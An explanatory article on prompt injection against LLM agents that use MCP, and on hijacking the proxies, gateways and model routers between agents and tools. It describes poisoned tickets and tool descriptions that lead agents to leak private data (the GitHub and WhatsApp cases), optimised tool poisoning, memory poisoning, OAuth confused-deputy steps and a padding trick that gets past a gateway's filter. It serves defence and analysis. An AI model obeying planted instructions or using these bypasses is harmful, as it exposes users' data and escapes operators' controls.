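# Prompt injection and the hijacking of proxies that connect LLM agents to sensitive tools and data

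## How agents reach tools and data through proxies

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around large language models (LLMs), in which an attacker's text makes the model follow instructions against the wishes of its operator or user. When the model can only chat, the damage is mostly limited to a bad answer. An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop with software that carries out the tool calls it writes. Hijacking an agent can do much more damage because it may have access to a company's email, source code, customer records or payment system.

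Agents usually reach those systems through a proxy, which is any software that forwards or translates requests between an agent and the model, tools or data it uses. Much of this traffic follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by two of the protocol's lead maintainers, reports more than 700 million downloads of its developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but an eightfold rise in a year still suggests many new connections.

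### One request, step by step

A manager at a software company might ask an AI assistant to summarise the new support tickets, which are stored in a help-desk service run by another company. The assistant also has tools for looking up customer accounts and sending email, because the manager uses it for those jobs on other days.

In MCP, the assistant application is called the host. For each service it connects to, the host starts a client, a component that communicates with exactly one server, the program that offers the tools. A server may run on the manager's laptop or on somebody else's machines across the internet. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, controls the connections and handles the user's consent. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers.

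The model needs a tool's description before it can use the tool. Each client asks its server for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments the tool accepts. The host then combines the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model, as the Model Context Protocol documentation explains. One entry might be a tool named "search_tickets", with a sentence about finding tickets by status and date. Whoever built the server wrote that sentence, and it goes into the model's context, the text the model works from.

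In *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), Anthropic announced a public beta that lets servers publish "skills" alongside their tools. Skills are written guidance, such as a step-by-step workflow, that Claude loads when a task calls for it. They update with the server, and users don't have to install them separately. This is convenient, but it also means there is no installation step when anyone would review the guidance.

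Once the tool list is loaded, the model writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format giving the tool's name and arguments (here, status: new). The model executes nothing. The host finds the call in the model's output, identifies which server offers the tool and has the matching client send the request. MCP's designers meant tools to be "model-controlled", so the model can select one without a person naming it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises that a human should always be able to deny a call, but "should" in a specification marks a recommendation, and the protocol doesn't require any particular way of asking the user.

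The call now arrives at the help-desk server, which in this example is a proxy. The proxy checks that the caller is allowed to use it, attaches the credential that the help-desk service requires and forwards the request in a form the service accepts. The client therefore presents one credential to the proxy, and the proxy presents another to the help desk. The model only has to write the call and need not see either credential.

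The help desk returns the tickets, the proxy packages them as a result, and the host adds that result to the model's context as text. The model reads it and writes either the summary or another tool call, perhaps because one ticket refers to an older one. One request commonly leads to several calls. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now houses MCP, gives an example in *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026): asking ChatGPT for help preparing for a meeting may trigger calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive.

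MCP isolates servers from each other by design, so the help-desk server cannot read the email server's traffic. But the host puts results from both servers into one context, and the model uses that context to write its calls to both. Text from the help desk can therefore influence an outgoing email without the two servers exchanging any data.

### What changed in July 2026

In earlier versions of MCP, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could assign a session identifier to keep track of earlier requests. The specification of 28 July 2026 removed both. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request must now include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, which are the optional features it supports. It is recommended, but not required, that the client also state its name and version. The client supplies all these details itself,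 and they describe only software, so a server can't use them to verify who is calling. For that, it has to rely on the credential sent with the request.

The motive was to make scaling easier. If servers store nothing between requests, any copy of a server can answer any request, and an operator can add copies as traffic grows. When a task needs stored data, such as the contents of a shopping basket, the server returns an identifier, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument in later calls.

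Requests over HTTP must now include the method and tool name in their headers. This lets intermediaries route and authorise calls without parsing the message body, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. A proxy that reads only the headers could detect that an agent is trying to send an email, but could not identify the recipient unless the server's developer had marked the recipient argument for copying into a header.

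### Three kinds of proxy

The help-desk server in the example is an **MCP proxy server**, which passes agents' requests to a third-party service while acting as a single registered client of that service. The registration usually uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one application to act on an account held elsewhere without sharing a password. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a common arrangement in which the proxy uses one fixed client identifier for requests from all applications, so many different agents can look like the same client to the help desk. The proxy receives the calls addressed to it and the data that comes back, but not the rest of the conversation unless the model copies some of it into a call's arguments. It can change the descriptions of its own tools, the requests it makes to the service and the results it returns, and the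 model has no independent way to check any of these.

A **gateway** puts many tool servers behind one address and applies authentication, routing and policy. If the manager's company ran one, calls to the ticket, account and email tools would all pass through it, making it much easier to detect that an agent had read a ticket and then emailed a stranger. A gateway can also limit the agent's tools. The Agentic AI Foundation points to GitHub's set-up for agentic workflows, where a gateway's allow-list determines which tools an agent can see, the MCP server is read-only, and write operations go through a separate job with its own permissions. Even a gateway with no security policy may change what the model reads. If two servers each offer a tool named "search", the specification recommends that the proxy combining them distinguish the two, for instance by adding a server's identifier before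 the name.

The **model router** sits between the host and the model provider, and it need not involve MCP. Developers use routers to manage keys, switch between models, cut costs and fall back on a second provider when the first one fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), which discusses coding agents. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a router handles a request. The host sends the request under a credential that the router issued. The router authenticates the host, picks one of its own accounts with a model provider, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. It then relays the answer as it streams back and records the usage for billing.

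Encryption does not protect against the router itself, because the host's encrypted connection ends there and the router opens a new one to the provider. The router therefore holds everything in plain text. For the manager's request, this includes the question, the tool descriptions, the full text of the tickets and the finished summary. The router also holds the model's tool calls before the host carries them out. If a router alters a call, the host executes the altered version because it has no other copy to compare it with. In the manager's case, the altered call might send an email to a different recipient. With a coding agent, it could run a shell command on a developer's machine with all of the developer's permissions.

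### Where injected text gets in

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In the direct form, the attacker is the person typing, such as a customer who gets a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker's text is in content the agent reads, and the person typing may well be the victim. Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported the direct form to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison popularised the name "prompt injection" that September. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023 and successfully attacked several systems, including GPT-4.

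In the support-ticket example, anyone who can write to the company's support address can put text in front of the model. Suppose a ticket begins with a complaint about an invoice, followed by text worded like an internal notice that tells whatever assistant is processing the queue to look up other customers' accounts and email the details to an outside address. The help desk stores this ticket like any other. The proxy fetches it with valid credentials because the manager asked for new tickets, and the host adds it to the context below the manager's request. If the model follows the ticket's instructions, it writes correctly formed calls to the account and email tools, both of which the manager is entitled to use.

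Tickets are the obvious route for an injection here, but any text that reaches the model can carry one, including the tool descriptions and skills supplied by the people who run the servers. MCP's specification also recommends that clients show the model a tool's execution errors so that it can correct its arguments and retry, which means that anyone who controls the wording of an error can also put text in the model's context.

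This can happen without an ordinary software bug. Before the model runs, software combines the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions, the manager's question and the tickets into one sequence of tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model processes. Markers show the boundaries between the parts, and training teaches models to treat the parts differently. But the markers are tokens too, and the different treatment is a learned tendency. A programmer can send a database a query with a blank for the customer's name, and the database will treat whatever fills the blank as a name, even if it is spelled like a command. A language model's input has no equivalent of that blank. How often a well-trained model still obeys the ticket has to be measured.

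### Hijacking the agent, hijacking the proxy

Hijacking means redirecting an agent, or the proxy it uses, to act for an attacker with the victim's access. The poisoned ticket hijacks the agent, so the proxies work as intended but the model writes harmful calls. When an attacker hijacks a proxy instead, the model may behave correctly. For example, a malicious router can replace the model's harmless call with another, or an attacker can exploit how the proxy handles consent to gain access to the manager's help-desk account. People confuse the two kinds of hijacking in practice, partly because the damage can look identical in a log, but they need different remedies. A malicious router can still change the calls of a model that never obeys planted instructions, and a fully secured proxy will still forward a hijacked agent's calls.

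Both are versions of an older problem. In 1988 Norm Hardy gave the name "confused deputy" to a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. His example was a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the system's billing file. A user who had no access to the billing file gave its name as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. In the support-ticket attack, the agent is the deputy because it uses the manager's access on behalf of the ticket's author. The same system can also contain a second deputy, the MCP proxy server. MCP's own security documentation applies the term to this server, which an attacker can trick into granting access to an account whose owner never approved it.

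Checking permissions did not help with Hardy's compiler because it had permission for every write it made. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation establishes what that caller may do. Behavioural assurance is evidence or a guarantee that actions will stay within stated limits even when the agent has been manipulated. For the manager, it might guarantee that no customer record is emailed outside the company during a request to summarise tickets, whatever the tickets contain. MCP does not provide this assurance. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), quotes the protocol's own documentation, according to which MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so whoever builds the hosts, servers and proxies has to enforce them.

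## Why proxies do not guarantee how agents behave

When the poisoned support ticket succeeds, the email server sends the customer records to a stranger while working exactly as its developers specified. Stricter versions of the usual controls would not help much, because they don't check whether the manager wanted the email sent.

### Identity, permission, integrity and intent

A proxy might establish four separate things about a request:

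- identity: who is calling
- permission: what that caller may do
- integrity: that nobody altered the message on the way
- intent: that the action is one the user wanted

Behavioural assurance depends on judging intent correctly, or on limits tight enough that misjudging it does little harm. The threat list in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) makes similar distinctions, with separate entries for improper authentication, missing access control, missing integrity checks and failure to distinguish input from instructions, which is the usual cause of unwanted actions.

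| Control | Identity | Permission | Integrity | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login with an access token | Yes, for whoever holds the token | No | No | No |
| OAuth scopes | No | Yes, by type of operation | No | No |
| Encryption in transit | Usually the server's only | No | Between two neighbouring machines | No |
| Schema checks | No | No | No, only the form of the arguments | No |
| Logging | A record for later | A record for later | No | No |

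An assistant usually logs in to an MCP server with a bearer token, a string that works for whoever holds it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server that supports authorisation to accept only tokens issued for it, so the email server must reject a token issued for the ticket server. The token identifies an account and a client application, but the assistant sends the same token whether the manager or a ticket prompted the call.

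Scopes are labels, such as "files:read", that limit what a token can be used for. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server can refuse the call and list the missing scopes. The client should then request a new token that combines the old scopes with the new ones, so an agent's permissions tend to grow over a long task. The user may then see a consent screen, but the exchange does not record why the agent made the call. A planted instruction could trigger the request for more access as easily as a genuine one.

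Encryption protects a message between two machines and ends at each proxy. The NSA notes that MCP has no integrity check of its own and recommends adding cryptographic signatures to sensitive messages, with expiry times to prevent replay. A signature would expose any tampering after the host signed the call, but not the poisoned ticket, because the host would sign the hijacked agent's call like any other.

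A schema check can confirm that an email call has a recipient formatted as an address, but an attacker's address would also pass. In its guidance, the NSA asks developers to also validate arguments against the context in which the tool will use them, which requires someone to write down what each context allows.

A log might help an investigator see afterwards that the assistant read a ticket, looked up several customers and emailed a stranger. However, the NSA reports that many MCP implementations keep no log or record only minimal operational data.

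### Identical requests get identical answers

A customer's details sometimes have to go to an outside address, perhaps because the customer has hired a new accountant. The manager could ask the assistant to send exactly these records to this address. The poisoned ticket could contain the same request, and the assistant would write the same call.

Suppose a check is a function C that takes a request r and returns "allow" or "block". If the manager's instruction and the ticket would both produce r, C(r) returns the same answer for both. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a check that blocks r 90% of the time stops 90% of the attacks that use r and 90% of the manager's own work that uses it. More training data or a cleverer rule wouldn't help either, because r doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases.

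This argument applies only where the wanted and the injected request are the same, and in many attacks they differ. If the company never emails account records to anyone, it can block every such call without blocking legitimate requests. The argument also assumes that the check uses only the request. The manager's question, the earlier calls in the task or a record of where the address came from could each be used to tell the two cases apart.

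Of the three kinds of proxy, only a model router normally receives the manager's question along with the calls. Even with a router, someone would have to work out from the text which passage led to the call.

The July 2026 revision of MCP removed the session that tied one call to the next, which made it easier for a proxy to end up seeing each call in isolation. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that a gateway now has to inspect every call, whereas before it might have concentrated on the start of a session. An operator can still group calls by credential and keep a history, but has to build that separately.

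### The GitHub case of May 2025

GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or a request) in a typical public repository. GitHub also publishes an MCP server that lets an agent read issues and code and propose changes on a user's behalf.

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), two researchers at a security company showed how an outsider could use that server to get at private repositories. The attack went as follows:

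1. The attacker opened an issue in the user's public repository, which held a small Pac-Man game. The issue complained that the project's author deserved more recognition and asked for additions about the author and the author's other work.
2. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.
3. The agent called the tool that lists issues, and the planted text entered its context.
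4. The agent looked up the user's other repositories and read private ones.
5. The agent put what it had found into a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. The pull request was in the public repository, so anyone could read it.

The pull request named private projects and disclosed the user's salary and plans to move to South America. Invariant Labs ran the attack on demonstration repositories and no company lost anything, although Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025), which gives the order of the tool calls, presents the case as a data heist.

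The server had a valid token, so there was no identity problem. The token covered the private repositories and allowed its user to both read private code and open pull requests. Nobody altered a message, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reports that the proof of concept used no bug in the server. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub alone could not solve the problem with a patch. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but according to the researchers, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

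The model did not clearly malfunction, even though its developers had trained it to resist manipulation, because it's not obvious what it should have done. In Docker's account, the user asked the agent to look at the open issues and address them, and an issue is a request for work, usually from a stranger. Adding a few lines about the author was arguably part of the job, but publishing the author's salary plainly wasn't, and an agent can only tell the difference by judging what the user would accept.

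Another objection is that the token gave the agent too much access. The NSA treats the case as a failure to limit access to particular repositories and operations. Docker makes the same complaint about the personal access tokens that developers commonly give their assistants, which open every repository the developer can reach. A token for the public repository alone would have prevented this leak, but it would also have kept the agent from working on private code, which is a large part of what developers want from a coding assistant.

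Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, and Docker built a version of that rule into its gateway. The rule avoids the identical-requests problem because it compares the repository in the current call with the one in an earlier call. But it would also stop a developer from copying a fix from one project to another. GitHub (2025) later added scanning for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. This blocks a serious kind of leak, but the text in the demonstration would probably have passed, because a salary or a plan to move abroad doesn't look like a credential.

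### Tool descriptions as a way in

The GitHub attack arrived in content that the agent fetched. An attack can also arrive in a tool's description, which the host loads before the user asks for anything. Few users read these descriptions. Because the host puts descriptions from all its servers into one context, the developer of one server can influence how the model uses another server's tools.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) demonstrated this. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server that could read and send WhatsApp messages, and to their own server, which offered a random fact of the day. At installation, the second server gave its tool a harmless description, which the user approved. On the next launch, it returned a different description with false instructions about how to send WhatsApp messages. The agent followed them and sent the user's chat history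 to the attacker's number.

The agent never had to call the fact-of-the-day tool. Running the malicious server in a sandbox would not have helped, because the server contributed only text. The WhatsApp server received an ordinary send-message call from its intended client, and WhatsApp's encryption then protected the stolen messages in transit to the attacker.

Cursor, the coding application in the demonstration, asked the user to confirm the message before sending it. The confirmation dialog showed a raw phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The same message also contained the chat history, but the user would have had to scroll right to see it, and Cursor hid the scroll bar. An approval like this shows that someone clicked a button, which is weaker evidence of intent than it appears in a log.

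In another experiment, the researchers attacked without a malicious server by sending the user a WhatsApp message containing planted instructions. The agent read the message and leaked the user's contacts. The researchers found this version slightly harder and had to adapt the wording. They guessed that models give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, possibly because of training.

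Other variants make a poisoned description harder to find. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that does nothing until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The model then forwards the conversation so far. An attacker could also choose a trigger that appears only in conversations containing something valuable, such as an access key. A tester who never produces the trigger would see a normal tool. The NSA, citing work by Shuli Zhao and colleagues, also warns that a tool from a malicious server can take the place of a legitimate one with a similar name, because many clients cannot specify a unique identifier for a tool.

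#### How often poisoned descriptions work

*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the version of tool poisoning in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool. The agent is connected to both the attacker's server and a legitimate one. When the user asks for something that normally needs one legitimate tool, such as a tool that reads files, the poisoned tool's description steers the agent to a more powerful legitimate tool, such as one that writes files.

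The researchers automated the writing of these descriptions. One model proposed five versions at a time. A second model acted as the victim on sample requests, to test whether each description redirected it, and a third tried to detect that the description was malicious. The system scored each version on both tests, kept the best and repeated the process for up to three rounds. The attacker did not need to see the real user's requests or the target model's inner workings.

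The results were tested in 12 agent settings on 548 cases from MCPTox, a collection built on 45 real MCP servers. The table gives the attack success rate for some of these settings, defined here as the share of valid responses in which the agent called the tool the attacker wanted.

| Model | Hand-written descriptions | Optimised descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.2% | 84.2% |
| o1-mini | 59.5% | 82.9% |
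| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 45.1% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 9.5% | 28.8% |

Optimising helped a great deal against some models and hardly at all against others. The most surprising result is that Qwen3 became far easier to redirect when step-by-step reasoning was switched on. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models pay closer attention to the tool specifications in their context, which would also make them more susceptible to attacks written into those specifications.

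The study's headline detection rate, as low as 0.3%, is for one scanner running on one model. With o1-mini as the underlying model, that scanner flagged 1.0% of the optimised descriptions, while a different detector flagged 31.4%. That second detector had caught 77.4% of the hand-written ones. Optimisation therefore made detection much harder but not impossible, and the authors acknowledge that stronger detection models catch more.

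All the models in the study are now old, and the researchers ran each setting once, so these rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current leading models. But whichever model is used, such an attack leaves records of an authenticated agent calling a legitimate tool, with no call to the attacker's server.

Li and colleagues also report that earlier injection methods, written for tool results, are much less effective in tool descriptions. That seems to conflict with the findings of the WhatsApp researchers, who found the description easier to exploit. Both findings make sense if an injection has to be worded for the place where the model reads it. In that case, a low success rate for text copied unchanged from one place to the other is weak evidence that the new place is safe.

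### What MCP leaves to implementers

The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and says they should distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless the server is trusted. The protocol cannot enforce these principles, as its documentation states. It is hard to see how it could, since a protocol only defines the messages that pass between programs, and a tool call does not show whether the host first presented the user with an honest dialog.

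A protocol can require a token for authorisation, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorisation optional. Servers that use HTTP and support authorisation should follow MCP's rules for it, while programs running on the user's own machine take their credentials from the local environment. The NSA reported in its May 2026 guidance that many implementations omit authentication entirely. Those that include it often fail to distinguish between roles, such as callers who may read records and callers who may delete them.

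The NSA also found that once a user has approved a server, its operator can often change what the server does or which data it reaches without asking for approval again, and users are frequently not told about the change. The WhatsApp demonstration used this gap in approvals. Closing it is awkward because honest operators may also change their servers this way for routine updates. A client that asked for fresh approval after every change would interrupt people often, mostly over harmless changes.

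MCP lets servers label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive, and a client can use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post from March calls these labels hints and warns that an untrusted server's labels may be false. Clients are supposed to allow for that, but in practice most trust any server the user has installed. Even an accurate label describes only one tool, and the post points out that the safety of an email search tool depends on what other tools the agent has. It also mentions GitHub's read-only mode, which would have prevented the pull request that leaked data, though only about 17% of users turn it on.

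Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* gives some idea of how many operators skip authentication. In April 2026 Censys, which scans the public internet, began connecting to MCP servers without logging in and asking what tools they offered. By 28 April, after four days, it had found 12,520 services on 8,758 IP addresses. By 6 May it had found more than 21,000 services, though part of that rise must be because the scan had only just started. Of the original 12,520, 1,056 advertised direct access to databases and 687 advertised control of the underlying system, including running commands.

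These counts cover what servers advertised. Censys inferred the categories from tool names and never ran a tool, so some of the services may be empty demonstrations or may ask for a credential later. One apparent production server full of access keys was probably a decoy. Only one server had openly harmful tool descriptions, which told agents to hand over private keys, and Censys judged it to be a constructed example. The scan therefore shows widespread carelessness about identity and permission but offers no evidence that poisoned descriptions are common.

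Operators of those servers could fix the exposure by requiring a login. Censys adds that a login would not remove the risk from an agent that connects legitimately, and cites the GitHub case as an example.

The NSA wrote before the July 2026 revision, which dealt with some older problems. The security company Akamai credits the new version with ending weak authentication methods and protocol-level session hijacking, but concludes that developers are now fully responsible for critical security boundaries. Kale cites the identifiers for stored data that replaced sessions as an example. Anyone who can read or plant one in the conversation may be able to use it, unless the server checks that it belongs to the caller.

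### Defaults in agent frameworks

Developers usually build an agent's control loop with a framework, a library that connects the model to its tools and memory. They might reasonably expect the framework to supply the checks that MCP leaves out.

*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) examined five frameworks and found that all of them could flag a suspected injection and then carry on. One component reviewed the agent's activity and raised the flag, but the controller only logged it. When the researchers made the agent stop at a flag, the pooled attack success rate fell from 48.3% to 10.8%. But with Grok-4 on AgentDojo, a standard set of injection tests for agents, the rate was still 47.3% even with stopping on, which the study attributes to the quality of the reviewer and to verdicts that the software could not parse.

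Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Containment Gap*, asked what three popular frameworks do by default. They audited LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI's Agents SDK against six principles:

- a policy check between the model's plan and its execution
- limits on the tools and parameters available in each session
- validation of anything the agent writes to long-term memory
- security checks wherever data passes from one stage to the next
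- verifiable credentials on messages between agents
- automatic monitoring that can intervene

Two raters scored three frameworks against six principles, and a third rater settled disagreements. None of the frameworks met any principle without configuration. OpenAI's SDK offered partial means to satisfy five of the principles, LangChain four and AutoGPT one.

The score is a little harsh in places. OpenAI's SDK fails on memory validation because it has no built-in memory, so a developer who adds none has no memory to poison. The audit also concerns frameworks, and a gateway might add some of the missing checks. But defaults still matter, because developers who don't know they need a safeguard often won't configure it.

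To test some of the gaps, the researchers built a simulated agent that decided welfare claims. After ten claims, they wrote one false policy note into its memory, and the agent then refused every eligible applicant from the targeted region. Hossain and colleagues got the same result with a small Qwen model, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. Under a more complicated eligibility policy, wrongful refusals in the targeted group rose 3.5-fold while overall accuracy held steady, so an official watching only overall accuracy would have missed the attack. A validator blocked the false note by checking the source and wording of each note before storing it.

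They also put a policy gate in front of the tools, with a list of permitted tools and file locations. All 100 malicious tool calls succeeded without the gate and none succeeded with it, and the check took about 0.13 milliseconds per call. This is a good result for a control that adds so little delay, but every call broke a rule that someone could write in advance. Fifty tried to read files outside the permitted folder, 25 contacted unauthorised services and 25 tried to modify protected files. The GitHub agent used permitted tools on repositories that its token covered, so a gate of this kind would have let it through unless someone had already ruled those repositories off limits.

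## How attackers take over the proxy itself

An attacker who can get the manager's access from the help-desk proxy doesn't need to fool the model, and the assistant may not be running during the attack. Some of these attacks exploit mistakes in proxies run by honest operators, while in others the operator is the attacker.

### Borrowing the user's access

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) proxy server has permission to act on many users' accounts at another company's service. The protocol's security guidance describes a confused-deputy attack, in which an attacker gets the proxy to let them use one user's permission by exploiting how that user granted it.

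When the manager first connects the assistant, the proxy sends the manager's browser to the help desk's authorisation page. The request includes the proxy's client ID, which is the same for every assistant. The manager approves the proxy's access to the account, and the help desk sets a cookie in the browser so that it can skip this approval next time. The browser returns to the proxy with a short-lived code, which the proxy exchanges for a token that works at the help desk. The proxy then sends the browser to the assistant with a second code, which the assistant exchanges for a token that works at the proxy.

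The manager has now let the proxy into the help desk and the assistant into the proxy, but the help desk only asked about the proxy. This becomes dangerous if the proxy also has open registration, meaning that any application can sign itself up as a new client without review. The attack then goes like this:

1. The attacker registers an application with the proxy and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send codes.
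2. The attacker sends the manager a link that starts an authorisation request for that application.
3. The manager clicks, and the browser arrives at the help desk with the proxy's usual client ID and the old cookie.
4. The help desk recognises the cookie and skips its consent screen.
5. The proxy receives the help desk's code and exchanges it for a token, as usual.
6. The proxy issues its own code for the new application and sends it to the attacker's address.
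7. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and uses the help desk through the proxy as if they were the manager.

The help desk followed its rules. The manager had approved that client ID, and nothing in the request showed that a different application was behind it.

Only the proxy can tell the applications apart, so the fix has to be made in the proxy. The guidance requires the proxy to keep a list of the applications each user has approved and to check it before sending anyone to the help desk. If the user hasn't approved an application, the proxy must show its own consent page with the application's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the code. Cloudflare gives the same instruction to developers who build MCP servers with its tools.

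An attacker can also craft a request that gets around the consent page if the proxy sets the cookie holding OAuth's "state" value before the user has approved anything. OAuth uses this random value to tie the end of an authorisation to its beginning. The guidance tells proxies to set the cookie only after approval.

The July 2026 version of MCP deprecates open registration, but proxies that still offer it remain vulnerable to this attack. A newer scheme identifies each application by the web address of a document describing it, which proves that somebody controls that domain. The scheme works less well for applications on the user's own computer because, according to the MCP documentation, the document can't prove which local program is waiting to receive the code. A malicious program could point to a well-known assistant's document, and the user would see the familiar name when asked to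 approve.

### Stolen tokens and state handles

Some proxies skip the second credential and use token passthrough, in which the proxy accepts a token that the help desk issued for another purpose and forwards it unchanged. An attacker who has stolen such a token from an unrelated application can use the proxy to extract data. The help desk's logs may attribute the requests to the wrong source, which makes the theft harder to investigate. Anyone with a token that works directly at the help desk, including an honest user, can also go around the proxy and avoid its rate limits and monitoring.

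MCP forbids token passthrough. Servers, including proxies, must accept only tokens issued for them. This rule is easy to enforce because a token's audience field can identify its intended recipient. The proxy therefore needs a separate credential for the service behind it.

An attacker who obtained a session identifier could also once impersonate its user. The July 2026 revision replaced sessions with state handles, which are identifiers for stored data. If a server doesn't check who owns a handle, an attacker who guesses or steals one can take over another user's shopping basket, or an approval process that is waiting for an answer.

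Handles are more exposed than session identifiers were in one respect, because they are in the model's context. A handle may end up in a saved conversation, and the model could copy it into a call to another server. Clients sent the session identifier in an HTTP header, which did not need to be in the model's context.

The remedy is to store each piece of state under both the handle and the user's identity, and to take that identity from the verified token. A stolen handle is then useless without the owner's token. Random handles that expire also help, but they protect less because they only make guessing harder. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri point out in *The New MCP Specification*, written for Akamai, that the specification tells developers to check the integrity of state returned by a client but sets no standard way to do it. They also warn about a new metadata field that clients fill in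 and nobody signs. A server that trusted an entry describing the caller as an administrator could expose another customer's records.

Model routers can be confused deputies as well. LiteLLM is an open-source router that many companies host themselves. It holds the company's keys for the model providers and gives each user a separate key that works only at the router. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-84377, that let any logged-in user choose where the router sent a request. The router attached the company's own provider key to the request, so the user could have it delivered to a machine they controlled. (CVE numbers identify publicly listed software flaws.)

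LiteLLM's developers had anticipated this kind of abuse and written a list of forbidden parameters, but the list was incomplete, and the check didn't look at parameters nested inside other fields. An earlier flaw also arose because the list omitted one parameter. A list of permitted parameters would have been safer, because anything the developers forgot would have stayed blocked. LiteLLM released fixes for CVE-2026-84377 in August 2026. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) cites another LiteLLM flaw, a database-injection vulnerability in the code that verifies users' keys.

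### When the gateway checks one request and the backend receives another

A gateway that authenticates every caller and applies a sensible policy can still fail if the server behind it receives something different from what the gateway checked. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes three faults of this kind in agentgateway, an open-source gateway hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation.

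The first fault was in how gateways translate tool calls into ordinary web requests. This translation lets agents use web services that don't use MCP, which many companies already have. Suppose a tool for reading tickets takes a ticket number, and the gateway inserts it unchanged into a web address. A "number" containing slashes or question marks can then change which record the request reaches or add options the tool was never supposed to offer. In the affected gateways, arguments could alter paths, query strings and headers.

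A researcher known as spacewander found this fault in agentgateway and three other projects, Higress, LiteLLM and Unla. It looks like a mistake that developers easily make when they connect one protocol to another, since the four projects use different programming languages and HTTP software and so didn't inherit it from a shared library. Agentgateway fixed its case, CVE-2026-29791, in version 0.12.0 by encoding special characters, accepting only the headers that the service's description declares, and refusing to let arguments replace protected headers. A program can reliably prevent this kind of injection because web requests, unlike a language model's context, have a standard way to mark text as data.

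The second fault was in how agentgateway inspected requests. Reading an entire very large request can exhaust a gateway's memory, so agentgateway, like many others, reads only up to a set limit. Before version 1.4.0, it passed that first part to the security policy without indicating that the rest was missing, then forwarded the complete request. Guan tested this with a rule that blocked any request containing a certain phrase. The rule blocked a short request, but when Guan put a long stretch of padding before the phrase, agentgateway passed only padding to the policy and forwarded the whole request to the backend.

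Since version 1.4.0, a policy can use the request body only if the gateway has read all of it. Otherwise the rule fails to evaluate. A "deny" rule that fails to evaluate does not block anything, so a request the administrator meant to block can still get through. Agentgateway's documentation recommends writing such a rule as a condition that the request must meet, so that a failed check blocks the request.

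The third fault combined one route's policy with another route's connection. Guan set up a sensitive server whose policy refused all traffic and a permissive server whose policy allowed all of it. The gateway still let a client open a session on the sensitive route. When the client then presented that session's identifier on the permissive route, the gateway applied the permissive policy and sent the tool call over the session's existing connection to the sensitive server.

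Agentgateway's advisory rates this flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity. It affected only installations that used MCP's older sessions and had several servers on different routes. Version 1.4.0 records which server each session belongs to and rejects a mismatch. The new MCP has no sessions, so this flaw can't occur under it, but the translation and inspection faults still can.

The July 2026 revision may also make it easier for a gateway and a server to interpret the same request differently, because the method and tool name now appear in the request's headers as well as its body. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that an attacker could put different values in the two places. A gateway that reads only the header might approve a harmless search, while the server reads the body and deletes a record. A server can prevent this by comparing the two and refusing requests where they differ. Separately, if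 a developer carelessly marked an argument to be copied into a header when it contained an access key, this would expose the key to every proxy and logging system on the route.

### Routers that attack their own users

The operator of a model router doesn't have to find a flaw, since every prompt and tool call already passes through the router in plain text. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, investigated how often operators abuse this access. They bought access to 28 routers from sellers on the Chinese online marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free routers from public communities.

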